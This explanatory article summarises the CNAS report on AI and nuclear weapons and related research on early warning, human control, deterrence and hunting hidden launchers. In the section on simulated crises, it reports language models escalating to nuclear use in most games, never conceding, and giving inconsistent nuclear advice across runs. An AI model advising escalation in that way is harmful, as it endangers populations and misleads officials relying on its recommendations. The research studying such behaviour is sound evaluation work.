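# "Averting AI Armageddon": the CNAS report on AI, nuclear weapons and US–China–Russia rivalry

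## The report and the nuclear order it describes

*Averting AI Armageddon* is a policy report on how military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) affect nuclear weapons and the risk of nuclear war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, released it on February 13, 2025. It covers the United States, China and Russia, and uses the term "AI-nuclear nexus" for the overlap between the two technologies.

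"Averting AI Armageddon" has four authors. Jacob Stokes is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program. Andrea Kendall-Taylor directs the transatlantic program, where Nicholas Lokker works on relations between the United States, Europe and Russia. Colin Kahl, now at Stanford University, was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. They wrote for people who work on foreign policy or national security but aren't experts on nuclear forces, AI or the three militaries. Two earlier reports in the same CNAS series each covered one rival. In July 2023, Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene wrote about US–China competition in military AI, and in April 2024, Samuel Bendett wrote about Russia's use of AI in its confrontation with the West.

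The introduction describes the report as a synthesis. The authors combine existing analysis from several fields and assess its implications, without a wargame or a probabilistic forecast. Little hard evidence was available, and more than a year later the political scientist Michael Horowitz still judged, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), that the integration of AI into nuclear forces was at too early a stage to assess empirically.

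The report has six parts. The first describes trends in AI and its possible military uses, the second covers the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons under three headings, and the third examines the factors that raise or lower the risk. The fourth summarizes how the three countries are modernizing their nuclear arsenals and bringing AI into their militaries. The fifth covers the diplomatic and military constraints on dealing with Beijing and Moscow, and the sixth makes recommendations to US policymakers.

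### Deterrence, warning and the order to fire

A state that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack might be tempted to try it. But if the enemy has 300 warheads and the attack destroys 90 percent of them, the remaining 30 could hit 30 cities, a loss that no plausible gain would justify. The ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force is called second-strike capability. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the condition in which each side recognizes that both have this capability. Recognition matters because surviving weapons deter only an attacker who expects them to survive. Missile submarines are attractive because they are hard to find, and the worry is that AI might make them easier to find.

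Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Horowitz adds that war is still possible under strategic stability, but it would start only because somebody deliberately chose it, never because one side felt it had to shoot before it lost the chance.

To retaliate, a country also needs a way to order its surviving weapons to fire. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of an attack and carry a leader's orders to the forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), relay a Pentagon account of how China's system may work. Infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an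 alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then probably confirm the track, which would leave the leadership time to launch a counterstrike before the first warhead lands. Russia and the United States likewise require two independent detection methods to confirm an attack before they treat it as real.

Launch on warning means firing at that point, after sensors report an attack but before impact. Missile silos cannot move, and one incoming missile that carries several warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten of them, so a government that waits for proof may lose much of its land-based force. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades to avoid that loss. But launching on warning would mean that a leader makes the most consequential decision possible on the basis of a few minutes of data. Kristensen and Korda put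 the number of warheads on high alert at 2,100 to 2,200, nearly all of them Russian or American. They also describe China as moving toward a similar posture, though in November 2025 Beijing repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

### Three arsenals

CNAS starts from the claim that China's buildup has ended the old two-power nuclear order, which Washington and Moscow dominated, and put a "more volatile" tripolar order in its place. These are the January 2026 estimates from Kristensen and Korda:

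| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

The stockpile is the figure to compare, since it covers the warheads the military holds for use. All of these figures are outside estimates, and some are uncertain. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile was about 4,600. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps updating, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) cite a Pentagon forecast that China will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. They caution that this depends on how many silos China builds, how many warheads go on each missile and how much fissile material it produces. The estimate for China rose by only 20 warheads during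 2025, and reaching 1,000 by the start of 2030 would take about 95 a year.

So "tripolar" describes where the nuclear order is heading better than it describes current warhead numbers. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Most Chinese warheads are also stored apart from their missiles. But China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either of the other two countries, and it would need those launchers to expand its arsenal quickly.

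A third large arsenal makes the balance harder to keep because two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but three states cannot each match the other two combined. If the arsenals are A, B and C, the first state wants A to be at least B + C, and the second wants B to be at least A + C. Adding the two conditions together shows that both can hold only if C is zero. With the stockpiles in the table, the United States would have to go from 3,700 warheads to 5,020 to match Russia and China together. Russia would then need 5,640 to match the United States and China, the United States would need 6,260, and so on without end.

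This is cruder than real planning. A state needs enough surviving weapons to retaliate, not a particular ratio of forces, and Kristensen and colleagues note that only Russia and the United States currently see a need for more than a few hundred weapons. But a third nuclear power complicates planning even by this milder standard. A state that has fought one rival must still have enough weapons left to deter the other, and any cut it negotiates with only one of them weakens it against the other. American planners are new to this problem. For decades, US strategy assumed a single primary nuclear adversary, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026).

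Arms control treaties have run into the same difficulty. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, the long-range weapons that can reach each other's territory. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. (The deployed totals in the table are higher largely because the estimates count bombs stored at bomber bases, which the treaty's own tallies did not.) It expired in February 2026, a year after the CNAS report came out, and nothing replaced it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough given the buildup by China, which was never a party to the treaty. Russian officials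 said they would keep to the central limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, but the two governments had already stopped exchanging data on their deployed forces in 2023.

### Four kinds of military AI

The second trend behind the report is the progress of AI. CNAS divides military uses of AI into four kinds: classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI, and autonomy. The summary doesn't define these terms, so the definitions below are the usual ones, and the examples come from other authors.

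A classification model sorts an input into a category, such as "tank" or "not a tank" for a patch of a satellite image. The obvious nuclear use is to recognize a missile launch in sensor data. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that today's early-warning systems already do some of this with semi-automated tools. Newer AI could change how those systems process, verify and present what they detect.

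Analytic and predictive models use patterns in data to estimate what is happening or what will happen next. The most common nuclear example is probably predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts which component will fail so that a crew can replace it first. One presenter at workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) listed it and logistics among the uses that should pose little if any risk to stability or nuclear control. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main role in NC3 is currently this kind of support work and that it has no part in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

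Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text, images or sound. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* treats the military use of these models as a possible influence on nuclear decisions, even when it happens far from any nuclear system. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), researchers tested a more direct role by having leading models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. No government is known to have given a language model such a role in real decisions.

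An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Horowitz's concerns include uncrewed vehicles armed with nuclear weapons. The closest existing example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Moscow said it tested in October 2025. People on shore can still make every important decision for a weapon that has no crew.

A single system can combine several of these. A classifier might flag a launch, a predictive model might estimate where the missile is heading, and a language model might write the paragraph an officer reads. The question of whether "AI" is dangerous in nuclear forces is therefore too broad, and the report's framework is meant to make it more specific.

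### Categories and factors

The framework has two layers. Three categories say where AI could create nuclear risk, and three factors say how serious a given case is. With the meanings usual in the field, they come to this:

| | Heading | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Category | NC3 | AI inside the systems that warn of attack and carry orders |
| Category | Structural elements of the nuclear balance | AI's effect on whether each side's forces could survive and retaliate |
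| Category | Entanglement | Conventional systems with AI that threaten nuclear forces, or appear to |
| Factor | Role of humans | What a person must decide or approve, and whether that person can check the machine |
| Factor | Single point of failure | Whether anything independent backs the AI system up |
| Factor | Offense-defense balance | Whether AI makes attack or protection easier, and by how much |

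CNAS's central claim is that any of the three categories can generate danger, but how much depends on the case. For example, two programs might both belong to NC3. One predicts when a radio transmitter will need repair, a technician reads the prediction, and a mistake means a late or unnecessary repair. The other is a country's only means of telling a missile from a satellite launch, and it reports directly to a leader with minutes to decide. A rule that banned AI from NC3 would treat the two programs alike, even though they differ clearly on the human and backup factors.

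An inspector could find out whether a particular program has a backup and who reviews its output, but couldn't determine the offense-defense balance from the program alone, because whether AI in general favors the attacker depends on what the other side builds. The summary also gives no rule for combining the three factors, so two careful people could apply them to the same system and still disagree about whether to allow it. The framework works well as a list of questions but is much less useful as a method for reaching a decision.

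Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability matters most. A government that trusts its forces to survive a first strike has little reason to take risks with AI, and a nervous one has more. This argument is compatible with CNAS's factors because they help to judge a system, while Horowitz is explaining which governments will build the risky ones. But it does suggest that the factors omit an important consideration, the government's motive.

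### Reception

The report had a modest reception. CNAS released it after Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit and just before the Munich Security Conference. The announcement, *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), came with an episode of CNAS's podcast, *Brussels Sprouts*, in which Kahl and Stokes discussed the findings with Kendall-Taylor, their co-author, and Jim Townsend. Stanford's security center, where Kahl works, listed the report, and CNAS promoted it again in a March 2025 roundup.

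Press coverage oversimplified the report. A typical article, StratNews Global's *Study Flags Perils Of Mixing AI With Nuclear Weapons*, lists single points of failure as a danger alongside entanglement and the automation of command, which mixes the report's factors with its categories. It also omits the idea that risk varies from case to case. This leaves only a warning that AI and nuclear weapons are a bad combination, a reading that the word "Armageddon" in the report's title invites.

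Specialists have since cited the report, but only in passing. Horowitz lists it in an opening footnote as one of twelve works on AI and strategic stability. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), like the CNAS report, divides the problem into three dimensions and begins with NC3, but this is a natural way to divide the subject and doesn't prove influence. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (2026), an essay for the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center, cites CNAS only for the shift from a bipolar to a tripolar order and links to the press release.

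## AI in nuclear command and early warning

Of the report's three categories, NC3 is the one where a software error could lead most directly to a nuclear launch. It is also useful for examining two of the factors, the role of humans and single points of failure, because it works as a series of steps, and one can ask who checks the machine and what backs it up at each step. The CNAS summary lists NC3 but doesn't describe how AI might fail in it, so the mechanisms below come from other authors.

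### From sensor to launch

Early warning begins with infrared satellites and radars that watch for missiles. Current software applies fixed rules to detect a launch and calculate its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, could recognize patterns faster, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). But Paul Scharre of CNAS told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and that he would expect one to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. That may be too sweeping for the sensors themselves, since missile tests and space launches provide plenty of examples of single launches, though there are none of hundreds of simultaneous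 launches during a war in which an enemy is jamming the radars.

Warning officers then combine the sensor reports and judge whether an attack is under way. AI could merge data streams that used to be separate. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that it has helped operators assess threats faster. Faster assessment would leave a leader more of the few minutes available, but it can also produce a wrong answer sooner. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already feared. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) links the resulting bias to the scare of 1983, when Moscow raised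 the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

Next, advisers tell the leader what is happening and what the options are. AI could summarize intelligence, compare courses of action or, long before any crisis, plan cruise missile flight paths. Mistakes from earlier steps could reach the briefing without being flagged. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, warns in his article for the Arms Control Association that nuclear decision-makers may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, because it was used in an intelligence product or a conventional sensor network. He wants advisers to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

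Finally, the order has to reach the crews who launch the weapons. Governments want the weapons to be always available on a proper order and never usable without one, which *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) calls the "always/never" dilemma. AI that predicts equipment failures helps meet the "always" requirement by keeping communications working. Software that authenticated or relayed orders on its own could be faster than people but might accept a false order or block a genuine one. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the order passes down a human chain of command in all known arrangements. The people in that chain slow the process, but they are also the last who could question an order that made no sense.

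### False alarms and shared errors

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a warning system needs an independent backup, the concern behind the report's single-point-of-failure factor.

Suppose an early-warning system checks for an attack once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. It is right 99.999 percent of the time but still produces about five false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and the system never misses one, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real, so an officer who trusted an alarm because of the system's accuracy would almost always be wrong.

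Adding a second sensor with the same error rate, and counting an alarm only if both sensors report an attack in the same minute, makes false alarms much rarer if the sensors' errors are independent. The chance of a joint error in any given minute is then 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, so joint false alarms come about once in 19,000 years. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 95 percent. Each sensor is no more accurate than before, so the whole improvement comes from the independence of their errors.

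Then an engineer routes both sensors through one AI model that interprets their data, and the model errs once in 100,000 checks. Each mistake appears in both channels at once, so the system is back to about five false alarms a year. The officer now has more reason to believe each one, because the two sensors appear to agree. To match two independent sensors, the model could err only once in ten billion checks, 100,000 times less often than either sensor.

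Even if only one in 1,000 of a sensor's errors has a cause that also causes the other to err, such as shared training data, joint false alarms occur about once in 190 years, a hundred times as often as with full independence. In real systems, errors also cluster in time. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor detects 99 percent of them, both together detect only about 98 percent. A government that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm might reject the rule for that reason.

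Something close to the shared-error case happened in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and set off a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI in charge of integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Agreement among the data feeds was worthless as evidence because a single fault lay behind them all, so somebody had to look outside the data. Similarly, a tool such as Pathfinder is much safer if operators can still consult the separate sensors than if they have only the fused picture.

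### The human in the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. How much protection this gives depends on who the human is, at which step they are involved, and what information they have.

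On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than the handful of missiles the system showed. Petrov is the standard example in arguments for keeping people involved, but his job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, like the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, would allow a government to replace an officer in his role with software. The American wording is broader and covers actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, although it's still unclear how much of the warning process that includes. We also can't infer from one officer's good judgment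 how often others in his position would get it right.

The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is harder to assess. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter does fairly well on the single-point-of-failure factor because it required both a detonation and a lost link. It also had a human in the loop, but that officer would have been cut off from any superior and would have known little beyond the system's output. On the other hand, a leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, so the system may have made a hasty launch less likely.

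In the weakest form of human control, the leader remains formally in charge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical command chain with no people in it until the end, when the system gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. This satisfies the usual pledge to keep a human in the loop. But the leader has only the information the system has selected, and so can't check it independently, just as paired sensors can't check each other independently once they share a model. Having only a few minutes to decide makes this worse. Some strategists doubt that human-in-the-loop commitments would survive such pressure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025). To be a real check, a person would need enough time and at least one source of information that doesn't pass through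 the same AI.

The person would also need to trust the machine neither too much nor too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Shanahan expects it to grow under stress and ambiguity. But in the one relevant tabletop exercise, which Wehsener and colleagues ran with US State Department sponsorship, players had more confidence in advice from human sources than in advice from machines. The researchers left the size of the gap for later work and suggested that familiarity with AI might reduce the distrust.

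I don't think these findings conflict. People may discount an unfamiliar machine in an exercise and still defer to one that has been right every day for a year. Distrust is also dangerous, because the machine might have classified an alarm as false. In the illustration above, a reviewer who caught nine in ten of the five yearly false alarms would let one through every two years on average. The review would add nothing if the reviewer approved every alarm, and the warning system would be useless if the reviewer rejected them all.

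### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are the obvious candidates for drafting advice for leaders, and two 2026 studies tested how they behave in nuclear crises.

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear move more escalatory than the player had intended.

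Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, came into use in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. These are the shares of its games in which each model crossed a threshold:

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
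|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

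The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the game's rules. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so players who wanted to win had a strong reason to escalate. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. The study had no human players, so it can't support a New York Post headline that called the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, nevertheless accepts the headline as accurate.

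In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models separate questions instead of staging a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and put each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

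The share of answers that picked one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. On average, the models picked a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since some countries' real doctrines rely more on early nuclear threats.

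The results on consistency are more worrying for anyone who might rely on such advice. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who ran a prompt only once would get a clear recommendation and no sign that another run might contradict it.

This study also has limits. Its multiple-choice questions left no room to consult allies, signal privately or ask for more information. It had no expert answers for comparison, and all the prompts were in English.

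Part of the gap between nuclear use in 95 percent of games and in under 2 percent of answers arises because each of Payne's games had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The scoring and the mounting pressure of a long crisis may explain much of the rest. Neither experiment tested what happens when a model advises human officials who can argue with it.

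### Would a leader delegate the launch?

Singer thinks much of this research addresses the wrong danger. He argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment, and that autocrats would be even less willing. There is also little military need, because nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose in advance and gain little from the rapid targeting that makes AI attractive in conventional war.

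This argument is persuasive when a leader is alive and able to decide, but less so for retaliation after the leadership is dead, which was Perimeter's purpose. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own AI-based "automated strategic response system". A leader who approved such a system could see it as a way to have their own decision carried out after their death.

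The more important reply is that AI can affect a launch decision even if no one delegates that decision to it. Singer pictures a president who asks an AI whether to strike, while Shanahan worries about a president who consults only people, all of whom have relied on AI for parts of what they say. A president's confidence in their own judgment does not protect against this. Singer accepts that AI can make war more likely through misperception and by enabling weapons that shorten the time to decide, so the two disagree less about the risk than about where researchers and governments should direct their attention.

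Besides speed, states may have another motive for delegating launch decisions to machines, which is to make their threats more credible. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but an automatic system would launch regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with surveys about a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

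*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that automation made nuclear threats more credible, which fits the British public's answers better than the politicians'. Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. Another survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording and also found automated threats more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The 117 members of Parliament surveyed put the chance of a strike at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when it was automated.

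The surveys also gave automation a considerable advantage, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that the system was on and had no hidden off switch. So the evidence suggests that a reckless government might be tempted by automation, which weakens Singer's "never", but it doesn't show that automated threats would work.

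### What is known about the three countries

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the State Department by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, described it as likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI. The public record since then consists largely of official statements, and experts disagree about what is already in place. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshops broadly agreed that AI is already part of some NC3 systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing, but Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. These experts may simply mean different things by "AI", since Mishra and Reiner count decades-old rule-based software, while Shanahan is mostly worried about newer systems.

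The United States is the most open of the three countries about AI in nuclear command. Its Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decision-making and would keep a human in the loop, as US law now also urges. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. But Strategic Command's statement is general and reveals little about individual programs, and the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

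China's shift toward launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls "early-warning counterstrike", makes the false-alarm problem more serious. Previously, China would have absorbed an attack before retaliating, so a false alarm need not have led to a launch. If Beijing now acts on warning, a bad enough sensor error could lead it to break its no-first-use pledge by mistake. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so only part of its force could respond that quickly today. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, but the most sensitive projects might never appear in published requests, and early-warning software might not count as nuclear decision-making.

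Russia has also said that humans will keep control. It requires two independent detection methods to agree, which is the right design if the two don't share software. Moscow has been willing to automate part of the process before, as it did with Perimeter. It is not publicly known whether modern AI has since been added to Perimeter or the warning network.

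## AI's effect on hidden nuclear forces and on conventional war

Even if a country keeps AI out of its own nuclear command, a rival could create nuclear dangers by using AI to hunt for the country's missiles or to fight a faster conventional war. CNAS puts the first danger under the structure of the nuclear balance and the second under entanglement. As with NC3, the explanations of how these dangers work come from other researchers.

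### Three ways to disarm a rival

In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut off the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

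AI is probably most useful against mobile missile launchers. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which they hide under netting or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China's parades of launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training a classifier. In most unclassified models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area means fewer warheads per truck. A truck that drives at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometers half an hour after the last sighting, but only about 35 square kilometers after five minutes.

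Horowitz points out that after spotting the truck-mounted launchers, the attacker must track them all simultaneously, pass their positions to the strike forces and wait for the weapons to arrive, while the launchers keep moving. AI can help track the launchers and relay their positions faster, but it does little to shorten a missile's flight time.

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. AI could combine weak evidence from sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake. A country could also place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But Horowitz says even this would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom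 Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Missile defense has to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell them apart from decoys that imitate their heat and radar signatures, all in under 30 minutes. AI could help identify the decoys, but it would need good data on them, which Russia and China have good reason to hide or falsify. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says that Washington is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

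AI can't do much to help an attacker block the order to fire by destroying a command bunker 700 meters underground. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way to block the order, and also the hardest to assess. It might only delay retaliation, though a delay would give the attacker more time to find launchers. The attacker couldn't test the malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Even a completely successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and the letter may order retaliation.

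### Three hundred launchers

To illustrate how good an attack on hidden launchers would have to be, suppose that a country has 300 of them and that the attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Success rate per launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | About 1 in 50 trillion |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
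| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

The last column is the success rate raised to the 300th power. To be 95 percent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker could miss only about one in 5,850. The success rate covers both finding and destroying a launcher, so an attacker who finds 99 percent of the launchers and destroys 99 percent of those would leave six survivors on average, twice as many as in the second row.

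Independence is a strong assumption because the same problem could affect many launchers at once. A decoy that fools the AI in one province would probably fool it in the next, and a leak an hour before the attack would send every truck out of its garage. In the extreme case, a single shared cause determines whether the whole strike succeeds, so a 99 percent success rate means a 99 percent chance that no launcher survives and a 1 percent chance that all 300 do. The average is still three survivors, but a complete failure is far more likely than under independence, and so is a perfect strike, which the table puts at 5 percent. Since nobody can rehearse such an attack, the attacker would have to guess the chance of a complete failure.

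People also disagree about whether three survivors are enough to deter, and Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that unless an attacker can destroy practically everything, the number of surviving weapons hardly matters, because even a few would be catastrophic. The other school, "damage limitation", has long guided US policy, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. An improvement from 90 to 99 percent changes little in the first view, but in the second it could make American threats to escalate more believable. Better data on AI can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what a leader would accept.

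Missile defense matters more after a successful first strike because it has fewer missiles to intercept. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one warhead and defenses stop 80 percent of those warheads. If the first strike has a 99 percent success rate against the launchers, the defenses raise the chance that nothing gets through from 5 percent to about 55 percent. With a 90 percent success rate, that chance is still only 0.2 percent. A missile defense that could not stop a full attack might therefore look useful to a government planning to strike first.

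### Can the hider keep up?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that AI is unlikely to break nuclear deterrence, mainly because a country hiding its weapons can respond, often cheaply. It can put netting over its roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. In a war it could also attack the satellites that watch its launchers. None of the simpler measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker has to defeat the silos, trucks and submarines at the same time. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could make the attack a disaster.

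They also doubt that a president would trust an AI that claimed to have located every Chinese weapon. Even a leader who trusted it might decline to attack, as American leaders did when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

The opposing case depends on a large lead in AI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such a lead could make a disarming strike feasible. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* assumes that the attacker would know the location of all the defender's nuclear forces except a few submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's own submarines could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a counterstrike. Missile defense would then intercept missiles from any forces the strike missed.

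The timing is a serious problem for forces that rely on launching quickly, but less so for submarines, which can retaliate long after the attack. The claim that only a few submarines are left to find also assumes that AI has solved the launcher problem. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a similar dispute. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike, while Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to be at least as useful for deception, as a "fog of war machine".

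The case for the hider is stronger as long as the hider has time to respond. Winter-Levy accepts this condition and says that dangerous periods could arise if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Hiders have fallen behind before, though never far enough to make a disarming strike possible. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because Moscow was slow to make them quieter.

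Predictions that AI will progress slowly also have a poor record. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research. Nine years later, AI is finding new mathematical weaknesses in encryption. Trucks, sensors and interceptors take longer to build than software, which gives states that hide their nuclear forces some protection. But a state could get more from its existing satellites by improving the software that analyzes their images, and its rivals might not notice.

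### Why fear is enough

A government may not be able to see a rival's progress, so it has to plan for capabilities that may not exist. For example, a country that wants 30 launchers to survive an attack needs 300 if the attacker can destroy 90 percent of them. If it fears that AI has raised that figure to 99 percent, it needs 3,000 launchers or many convincing decoys.

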